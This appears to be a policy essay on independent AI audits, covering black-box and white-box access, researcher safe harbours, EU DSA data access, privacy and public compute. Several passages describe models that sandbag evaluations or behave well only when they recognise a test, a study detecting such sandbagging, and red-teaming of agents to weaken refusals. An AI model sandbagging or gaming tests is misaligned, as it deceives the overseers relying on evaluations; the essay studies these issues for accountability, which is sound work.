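*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. It favors queries because they test the system people actually use, work on any type of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. Testing the system in use is a real advantage over white-box methods, because a researcher who finds a suspicious pattern in a model's internals still has to show that it affects what the model does. When an agent deletes the wrong files, it has clearly done something bad.

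But a buyer can't learn from the tracker why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats, or whether a low-scoring model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't fully check the quality of the scenarios.

### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the standard argument that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. It gives three reasons for white-box access. First, auditors can attack the model more effectively, because they can use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would most weaken a refusal instead of guessing. Second, they can study the internal causes of a behaviour and so better predict what the model will do in new situations. Third, they can fine-tune the model to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.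 The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access, its term for access to contextual information, which would help auditors choose what to test.

The argument for giving auditors access to a model's weights is strongest for claims that something is absent. A single successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, and black-box access is enough to find one. To support a claim that no practical attack exists, an auditor needs to have searched at least as well as a determined attacker would. If the weights might leak, the auditor has to assume that the attacker has them.

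Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute tested part of this in 2025. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which then deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that read the models' internals looked more promising but weren't reliable either. Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

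This supports Casper and colleagues on the limits of queries, but it also suggests that "white-box" is too broad a category. For this problem, an evaluator who can fine-tune the model through a service without seeing its weights might do better than one who can see all the weights but can't train the model. It therefore seems more sensible for a law or contract to name the tests an evaluator must be able to run than to demand "full access". The EU's Code of Practice expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but leaves much of that term's meaning open.

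### Legal risks for uninvited researchers

Researchers who test a model without an invitation often have to break the developer's terms of service to run useful tests. The terms commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a study of how well the safeguards work consists largely of such attempts. The developer can easily respond by closing the researcher's account, which can end a study halfway through. Losing the account can also prevent the researcher from repeating a test on the next version of the model, and the test soon loses its value if nobody can repeat it.

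Lawsuits are a less likely but more frightening risk for researchers. In the United States, both prosecutors and private companies can bring cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization." In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed a related part of the law, so people who are allowed to use a system don't violate that part merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether a study of, say, racial bias in a chatbot counts as security research.

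Copyright law poses a further risk, because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on protected works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, following the Copyright Office's advice, declined to create a similar one for research on bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. If that is right, reforming copyright law alone would help very little.

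Longpre and colleagues proposed a researcher safe harbour in 2024 to deal with these risks. Developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws (the legal part), and not to ban the accounts of researchers who do it (the technical part). Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker by their prompts, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals against bans.

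The technical part is probably more valuable, since companies ban accounts much more often than they sue, and they don't need a judge to do it. It is also harder to write, because an attacker might enrol as a researcher. The company would still want to monitor the account and stop anyone who seemed to be collecting weapon instructions instead of measuring refusals. One workable rule would let a developer pause a registered researcher's account but require it to give a reason within a few days and let somebody outside the company review the decision.

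Companies have since adopted these protections piecemeal. Several developers already had policies that protected people who reported conventional security flaws, such as a way to steal user data, but these policies often didn't cover research on what a model says or does. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research and adopted it for its own systems. The safe harbour protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have signed up.

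Calls for more protection have continued. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* asked for legal protections for outside evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues list "targeted safe harbors" among their next steps for policymakers and developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed in September 2026, asks developers to give even invited evaluators reasonable protection against retaliatory litigation over unflattering findings.

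### The AEF-1 standard

An invited evaluator may still have too little time or computing power, or a contract that lets the developer edit the report. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations, founded and chaired by the nonprofit lab Transluce. Its first standard, AEF-1 (Stosz and colleagues), is meant to define the minimum conditions an evaluator should accept. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist dated 4 December 2025.

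Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its main conditions:

- **Access.** Evaluators need at least open-ended query access, which means that they write their own prompts. Ideally they also get access to the model's internals.
- **Resources.** They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, as well as to run a fixed list once.
- **Time.** They need long enough for a thorough assessment.
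- **Analytic autonomy.** They decide what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results.

These conditions depend on each other. In the bioweapon example, an evaluator might have a version without safeguards but only three days to use it. If the model does badly on the virology exam on the first day, there may be no time to try fine-tuning, and the evaluator will have to report a low score that could be the result of weak testing. The developer could then quote that score as independent evidence. Since hurried tests tend to find fewer problems, limits on time and resources usually favour the developer, even if nobody intends this.

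Transluce, the evaluator METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early adopters. A published checklist at least lets readers see the conditions an evaluator worked under. A finding of no serious problem means much less from an evaluator who had a week of queries than from one who had three months with the weights.

However, AEF-1 can't give researchers access. Adan and colleagues note that it assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be judged by it, which leaves out most researchers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that it doesn't address the leverage developers gain from controlling future access. An evaluator may be completely free to publish but know that a harsh report could mean not being invited back. A voluntary standard can't easily solve this problem, because the developer can decline to renew access without explaining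 why. A contract covering the next three models would reduce the developer's leverage, and a legal right to access would reduce it more.

### What a government can do

A government can protect researchers who test models without an invitation, require developers to give access, broker voluntary access, or fund facilities where researchers can work on models safely.

Legal protection for researchers is the cheapest option. A legislature could declare that good-faith testing is not computer misuse and that contract terms forbidding it are unenforceable. This would help anyone with an account, including critics whom no developer would invite, but it would not give them more than black-box access to a closed model. The protection also needs limits, because someone who stole customers' data could claim to have been doing research. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only researchers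 who follow established best practices.

Compulsory access can go much deeper. The European Commission, for example, has the power to evaluate general-purpose models and can appoint independent experts to do it. The EU AI Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the Commission's draft rules would specify that this includes the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed the draft partly because clear wording would reduce the risk of long legal battles over what the Commission may see.

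These powers serve the Commission's own inquiries, though, so a university group that wants to study whether chatbots give worse medical advice in Polish than in English can't invoke them. The EU does give vetted researchers a right to data from large online platforms, but that right doesn't cover the insides of a model. To create a similar right for models, lawmakers would have to decide who qualifies, which questions justify white-box access and who pays for the developer's time.

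A government brokers access when it persuades developers to take part in tests that it helps to organise. In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a month-long public competition to make AI agents misbehave. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. The organisers targeted 44 specific harmful behaviours and kept the models anonymous during the event. Participants did not risk breaking the rules by attacking the models, because the competition invited them to. The organisers paid $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per successful attack.

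Brokered access can start quickly and without a new law, but developers can limit or end it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says its members implement third-party assessments "where appropriate". Developers with something to hide most need outside scrutiny, but they are the least likely to agree to it when access is voluntary.

If a government could choose only one of these measures, protecting researchers would probably be best for ordinary research, since it costs little and doesn't depend on developers' permission. But it wouldn't help researchers answer questions about hidden abilities or undisclosed test results. For the most capable models, a regulator needs the power to require deeper access and to send in outside experts. Public facilities could make both kinds of work easier if developers can safely put their models in them.

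### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons not to hand over weights. Someone who stole a copy could run the model without safeguards and sell it to competitors, and the developer could not take it back. University computers are generally less secure than a frontier developer's. Records of training methods are sensitive too, because a rival could save months of work by reading them.

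Researchers can study a model's weights without having their own copy. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator works in the developer's offices, on its machines, and leaves with notes that the developer has checked for secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share directly. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

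Researchers can also run experiments remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project with funding from the National Science Foundation, keeps large models on its own servers. A researcher writes a short program that might run a prompt, record the calculations in one layer of the model, change some of them and report how the answer differs. The server runs the program and sends back the result. The project shows that researchers can do white-box work without downloading a model. However, it hosts open-weight models, so it doesn't show that developers would accept the arrangement for closed ones.

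A developer could run a similar service and limit how much data leaves it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At a limit of 100 megabytes a day, a researcher would need about 27 years to copy the whole model, even if every byte taken out were part of the weights. The limit wouldn't stop someone from learning trade secrets from a small amount of output, so the developer would still need to vet the researchers.

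The most ambitious technique lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. It uses a secure enclave, a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. The developer loads encrypted weights and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The chip provides a signed record of exactly which program is running, so both can check that it is the one they agreed on. The program then runs the test and releases only the agreed result. The nonprofit OpenMined has piloted this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Evaluating a current frontier model would need many chips working together, which is a considerably harder engineering problem.

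An enclave works well for a test that both sides can define in advance, such as the virology exam, but poorly for exploration, because the evaluator can't see the unexpected answers that would suggest better questions. A visit or a remote service gives the evaluator more freedom, but the developer then has more to check before releasing anything, and it might remove embarrassing results along with secrets. To guard against this, the AI Evaluator Forum letter accepts redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. But a developer can describe many embarrassing facts as security matters, so someone outside the company would need to be able to review the redactions.

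## Access to data held by developers and platforms

Testing a model shows how it responds to the prompts the testers thought of. To answer many other questions, researchers need data such as the model's training data or records of how people use the model and what happens to those users afterwards. Developers hold this data and rarely let outsiders see it. Researchers also need good test data, which governments can build or publish themselves.

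Training data can reveal problems that prompting a model would not. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators, led to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Testing the generators could not have shown that these images were in the training data, because a model may produce such images without having learned from real ones. The researchers could check only because LAION had published its dataset. The training-data summaries that the EU and California require would not have given them enough information to find the images.

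Usage records show how often something happens in real life. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A tester can grade ChatGPT's answers to imaginary users in crisis, but can't learn from them how many real users are in crisis or check OpenAI's estimate. Chat logs don't record whether those users later got help, so a study of that would have to link the logs to health records.

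Companies that use AI but don't develop it have the same difficulty. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) says these companies rarely have the information from developers that they would need to evaluate a tool in their own setting.

### How Article 40 works

The most developed legal right to this kind of data is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

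Researchers who study these risks can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. For non-public data they have to go through a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal. They must prove that they belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, justify the data they want and explain how they will protect it. They also commit to publishing their results free of charge.
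2. The national regulator (the Digital Services Coordinator) of the country where the company has its EU base decides within 80 working days, but can extend the deadline. Researchers may apply through their own country's coordinator, which gives only a preliminary opinion.
3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the deadline and the means of access, and publishes an overview. For sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data on a protected server without receiving a copy. The operator has to log their access and provide enough computing power for the project.
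4. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or expose confidential information. It has to propose an alternative. Commercial considerations can change how researchers get access, but are not an automatic ground for refusal.
5. If the company rejects the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the mediation fails.
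6. The company provides the data with documentation such as codebooks. It can't restrict the researchers' choice of analytical tools.

The stage for changes can take up to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. Mediation can add 65 working days. Researchers wait nearly eight months if every stage runs to its limit, and longer if the coordinator extends its deadline or the company goes to court.

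### Results since October 2025

The portal opened in late October 2025. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). No researcher had received any data by then (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight applications the coordinator received by the end of 2025 (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

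By mid-September 2026, coordinators had not yet approved any applications for non-public data, according to Bruns's notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's rejected application in *If at first you don't succeed*. They and a colleague applied on the day the portal opened, and two members of the team had previously taken part in a pilot on how to run the procedure. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal guidelines for moderators. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. The regulator did not accept their proof that they worked at universities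 because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before the regulators had published much guidance and treated the application like one for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security officers. This explains an early failure fairly well, but it is a less convincing explanation for zero approvals in September, seven months after the Irish guidance came out.

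Ireland is a bottleneck. Its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). The law firm Matheson says that each case involves more parties than the regulator is used to, and that the regulator must judge both the company's security concerns and whether the research would help identify a systemic risk.

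Applicants must also describe data they have never seen. Companies have to publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller considered these superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A researcher who wants to read moderators' internal discussions might therefore first have to argue that these are data.

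### The fine against X

Researchers have had more success getting access to public data, though mostly after disputes. Some platforms approve most applications for it, while X has rejected about three quarters. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. The Commission found that X's blue "verified" badge, which anyone could buy, deceived users, that its public archive of advertisements lacked required information, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

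*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made the Commission's full reasoning public in January 2026, presenting it as evidence of censorship. The document is useful to researchers because it contains the Commission's interpretation of their rights, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains.

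In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and researcher-access duties and gave it six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026)). X is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. If X keeps to its plan, researchers will have proper access in January 2027, about three years after the Commission opened proceedings.

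A national court was much faster. On 17 February 2026, a court in Berlin ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to its public data through an API, without quotas, until the end of June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, report that the group wanted to study risks ahead of the Hungarian elections. A three-year wait would make the data useless for such a study, so a right that researchers can enforce themselves seems worth having. However, Peers notes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

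### Does Article 40 reach chatbots?

The EU right of access to data covers at least one AI chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The company has until the end of December to comply, so nobody has yet been able to test the right against it. An application filed in early January 2027 should get an answer from the Irish regulator around the end of April.

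AI features inside other designated services were already covered. Some of the 49 applications concerned such features, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X. But the only other designated search engines in August were Google Search and Bing, so researchers can't use Article 40 to study Claude.

The scope of ChatGPT's designation is disputed. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part that retrieves information but not "the part that talks", and that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Before the decision, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT was a hybrid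 of both categories.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how ChatGPT responds to teenagers who mention self-harm. Many of these conversations involve no web search, so on Stan's reading OpenAI could refuse to share the data. The researcher could reply that the DSA covers risks from a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and that the same model writes the answers with or without a search. That argument seems reasonable to me as the law is written, but no court has ruled on it.

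In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

### What would transfer to AI developers

The most valuable feature of Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act for AI is that a regulator, not the company, vets the researchers. The company can't end their access because they published a critical paper, whereas it might not rehire an invited evaluator after a harsh report. The narrow grounds on which a company can object to a data request, and its duty to propose an alternative when it does, would also work well for AI.

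Some of the same kinds of data could be requested from AI developers. The Commission's examples include the results of A/B tests, which AI developers also run. In these tests, a company gives different versions of a feature to different users and compares what they do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The update had done well in trials with users. An outside researcher with the trial data could have checked whether the users who liked the new version were also the ones it flattered most. Training data isn't among the Commission's examples, but the list is open-ended.

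Other features fit AI badly. The threshold of 45 million users makes sense for social media, where harm grows with the audience, but a model with few users could still help one of them build a weapon. When a hospital's software runs on a developer's model, the hospital's patients may not count as the developer's users, and the developer may not keep records of their use. Eight months is also a long time when developers replace their models every few months.

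The biggest difference between chatbots and platforms is that almost nothing people do with a chatbot is public. Access to public data has worked better so far than the rest of Article 40, but it would yield very little for chatbots. A law for AI developers would therefore have to rely on the route for vetted researchers, which had produced no data by September 2026. The law would probably need to set shorter deadlines, let the regulator approve researchers once instead of for every project, and require every large developer to keep a standard set of records.

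### Michigan's unemployment system

A case in which an official had every legal right to the data shows why such records are needed. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims, and in many cases let it decide without human review. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated decisions and found that 93% were wrong. The penalties could reach four times the disputed sum.

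Michigan's constitution gives the state's auditor general the power to audit state agencies, so the auditor needed no vetting. But the auditor could not get usable data from the agency and its vendor.

To find out why an AI system accuses innocent claimants, an auditor needs the information the system had about each person, the rule it applied, whether an employee looked at the case and how any appeal ended. No legal power can recover these records if the software stores only the final decision, and the auditor depends on the vendor's help if they are stored in a format that only the vendor understands. A government that buys AI can address both problems by specifying in the contract which records the system must keep and requiring the vendor to demonstrate a complete export before the system goes live. This is much cheaper than reconstructing the data after thousands of people have complained.

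### Privacy, data vaults and aggregation

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and most don't expect a researcher to read what they wrote. Removing names doesn't solve this privacy problem. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chat logs contain far more detail than searches, so they may make people even easier to identify.

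One solution is a data vault, such as the secure environments under Article 40, from which researchers can take only checked results. Vaults prevent mass copying, but researchers may still read private conversations, and their findings are harder to verify. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that peer reviewers may be unable to see the data, and that some results may be too sensitive for an ordinary journal.

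Researchers who work in a vault also depend on whoever runs it. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, the experts lost part of their work when data on one machine disappeared, and the two sides disagreed about who was to blame. A vault run by the regulator or a university would avoid this particular conflict.

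The other main solution is aggregation, in which researchers see only totals. A company can withhold any total that covers fewer than, say, 100 people, or add random noise to the numbers. Under differential privacy, a mathematical standard for such noise, a parameter ε sets how much the published result can depend on any one person. A common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to a simple count. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, which is a fraction of a percent of a count of 10,000 conversations but enough to make a count of 8 meaningless.

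Aggregated data works well for common behaviour but badly for rare harms, which are often what safety researchers want to study. Totals also leave out the order of events, so a researcher can't tell from them whether a chatbot encouraged a user's delusion over three weeks or responded badly once.

Errors are also harder to spot in aggregated data. Facebook gave researchers a large set of aggregated data on how people interacted with links, and in 2021 admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those without a clear political leaning. A researcher noticed only because the numbers didn't match another report that Facebook had published. Platforms could reasonably publish aggregates for everyone and give a few vetted researchers access to the underlying data, partly to check that the aggregates are right.

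### Test data from governments

Governments can avoid most of these disputes by supplying the data themselves. Goodman recommended federal investment in datasets that test AI systems for equity, efficacy and other qualities. Governments hold records that no university could collect, and they can let many developers test systems on those records without giving anyone a copy.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has for years tested face recognition software that developers submit, running it on its own computers. For a 2019 study of demographic differences, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white.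 Several algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap for Asian faces, which suggests that the training data may have mattered. The people in the photographs had not agreed to this use of their images, but keeping the images inside NIST limited the risk to them.

NIST also shares test data openly. Since 1992 its Text Retrieval Conference has given researchers common collections for comparing search methods, made up of documents, questions and judgments of which documents answer each question. In a 2010 assessment for NIST, RTI International estimated that every dollar invested in the programme had brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. Such estimates depend heavily on what people say they would have done otherwise, but the programme cost so little that even a much lower return would have justified it.

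Models may have trained on public test questions, and outsiders can't check secret ones for mistakes. A government could therefore publish a sample of the questions, keep the rest secret, and release them once it has written replacements. Outsiders could then judge how good the test had been.

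## Public computing power for independent research

Running a test costs money even if a government supplies the questions for free. Companies that sell access to their models usually charge by the amount of text processed. Researchers who run a model themselves need expensive chips. A government can give researchers money for these expenses or let them use its own computers.

### What a test costs

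Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 tasks, repeats each one 10 times because the model's answers vary, and allows 200,000 tokens per run. That makes 2 billion tokens, or $20,000 at $10 per million.

List prices are a poor guide to the cost of running AI agents, because an agent rereads much of the same material at every step and companies often bill repeated text at a steep discount. Measured costs are more useful. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reports costs for agents that attempted hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. A run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, the researcher's 10,000 runs would cost about $100,000.

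The researcher could save money by lowering the token limit, but might then report that a dangerous model is harmless. AISI's agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, with 2.5 million tokens the best models had an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing one that takes the human about 14 hours.

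On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. But tests of long tasks will probably get more expensive as models become able to complete them. AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a human an hour, and billions for work that takes a human a week. Even at $1 per million tokens, 10,000 runs of a billion tokens each would cost $10 million.

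A researcher who hosts an open-weight model pays for computing time instead of tokens. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. On Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, four chips share a node with about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Less than half of that is fast memory, which should ideally hold the whole model, so the researcher would want three nodes, or 12 chips. Running them for a 30-day month takes 8,640 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $26,000, however many prompts the researcher sends.

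Repeated fine-tuning costs more. If each experiment uses 64 GPUs for a day, and the researcher tries ten sets of training examples five times each, the study needs 76,800 GPU hours, or about $230,000 at the same price.

Plenty of useful research needs much less computing power than this. Adan and colleagues report that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 GPU hours to study how much training data speech recognition needs in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A shortage of computing power mainly holds back people who want to test agents on long tasks or experiment on large models.

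### Four public programmes

| Programme | Capacity | Public budget | Who may apply | How it allocates time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips' worth, spread over many providers | $35 million over five years for the operations centre | US researchers and educators | Monthly rounds |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | None as of May 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
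| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel chips in April 2026 | More than £350 million on the two main machines by 2030 | UK researchers, public bodies and companies | Small awards all year; large ones by peer review and a partial lottery |
| EU AI factories | 15 sites planned by 2026 | €7 billion for the EU's supercomputing programme, 2021–2027 | Researchers (free) and companies | Calls for proposals |

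NAIRR gives researchers access to computers, data and models that federal agencies, universities and companies provide. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The $35 million goes to the San Diego Supercomputer Center for coordination, a national portal, training and user support, not for buying chips.

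Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), while Bristol advertises 21 exaFLOPS for Isambard-AI. The two have similar numbers of comparable chips, but Bristol's figure is for less precise arithmetic, which is faster, so Isambard-AI isn't five times as powerful.

California's transparency law, SB 53, provides for a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and report by 1 January 2027. But this provision is "operative only upon an appropriation", according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. As of May 2026 the legislature had not provided the money and nobody had appointed the members, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. Meanwhile, Californian campuses have built a smaller shared network, CENIC AIR, which had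 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses by March 2026 (SDSC, 2026). The campuses own the equipment, and two central organisations run it.

The British programme publishes the most detail about its awards. According to UKRI, the national research funder, newcomers can request 10,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI or another machine, Zenith, to use within three months. That would be enough to host the trillion-parameter model for a month. Larger projects could apply for 50,000 to 1.4 million hours under the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026). The call offered up to 8 million hours in total, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI's chips could deliver in a year. Applicants had to review up to five other proposals. The best proposals get time first, and a partial lottery helps choose among the middle group.

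It is unclear how much of this computing power goes to safety, evaluation or audit work. Britain's 2026 call listed six priority areas, including fusion energy and medical research but not AI safety. A safety researcher could have applied under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and software tools, but would have had to present the project as a contribution to science. Bristol mentions one project on how easily AI agents can be corrupted. A presentation by STFC (2024), a public research body, listed the AI Safety Institute (as AISI was then called) among those with a claim on Isambard-AI's capacity, but gave no amount.

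In the United States, "interpretability, security and trust" come last among NAIRR's four goals. When the pilot began, OpenAI promised it up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social impacts, which would pay for about ten agent tests of the size estimated above. For the EU, even the basic figures in the table come from the UC CalCompute Coalition's international comparison, which doesn't break down use by purpose. Governments could easily provide this breakdown by publishing the GPU hours they award for each purpose.

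All of these programmes are tiny by industry standards. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres and servers. At that rate, it spends more in an hour than NAIRR's operations centre receives in a year. Britain plans to invest up to £2 billion in public computing by 2030, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Meta spends about that much every two weeks.

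But this comparison understates what the public programmes can do, because checking a model takes far less computing power than building one. The 8 million hours in Britain's call would cover about 100 fine-tuning studies of the size described above. How governments allocate their computing time probably matters more for accountability than whether they have as much of it as Meta.

### Having access and having control

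A researcher can have enough computing time but little say over the test. Adan and colleagues developed the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) to tell these apart.

Power over a test has two parts. People with design authority decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. People with infrastructure authority control the computers, data, money and model access that the test depends on. Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use these resources, such as who is eligible, how long they can use them and whether they can renew. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the setting it is meant to describe. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

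Adan and colleagues applied PAAI to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. They searched more than 200 sources for projects with enough documentation, and three researchers coded each project separately before agreeing on a result.

| Arrangement | Projects | Who designed the work | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | 4 | Outsiders, with African input in one case | Outsiders | None or minimal where assessed |
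| Dependent innovation | 5 | African teams | Outsiders, or the project ran no models | Partial where the team ran models |
| Constrained independence | 3 | African teams | African teams, fully or in part | High in two, partial in one |

In one extractive project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans but had no role in the design or analysis. The researchers in Barcelona who designed and ran the study needed only one ordinary graphics card, so giving the hospitals a supercomputer would not have changed much.

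The Uhura project depended on companies whose models it tested. Masakhane, an African research community, designed the benchmark and translated two English tests into six African languages, but ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' own services. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published freely, but the companies could have ended its access. By contrast, a team at South African universities was highly independent because it used its own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers who labelled the data.

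Adan and colleagues conclude that control over design without control over infrastructure never produced more than partial independence. They concede that this is partly true by definition, since they define independence to include being able to run and repeat a test. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They count a grant as something the evaluator controls, although grants end. They also give the South African company Lelapa AI partial control over its cloud credits from Microsoft, because its investors' money offered some protection, but treat credits in other projects as external. The cases do show convincingly that a shortage of chips was often not the main problem.

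### Kenya's role in the joint tests

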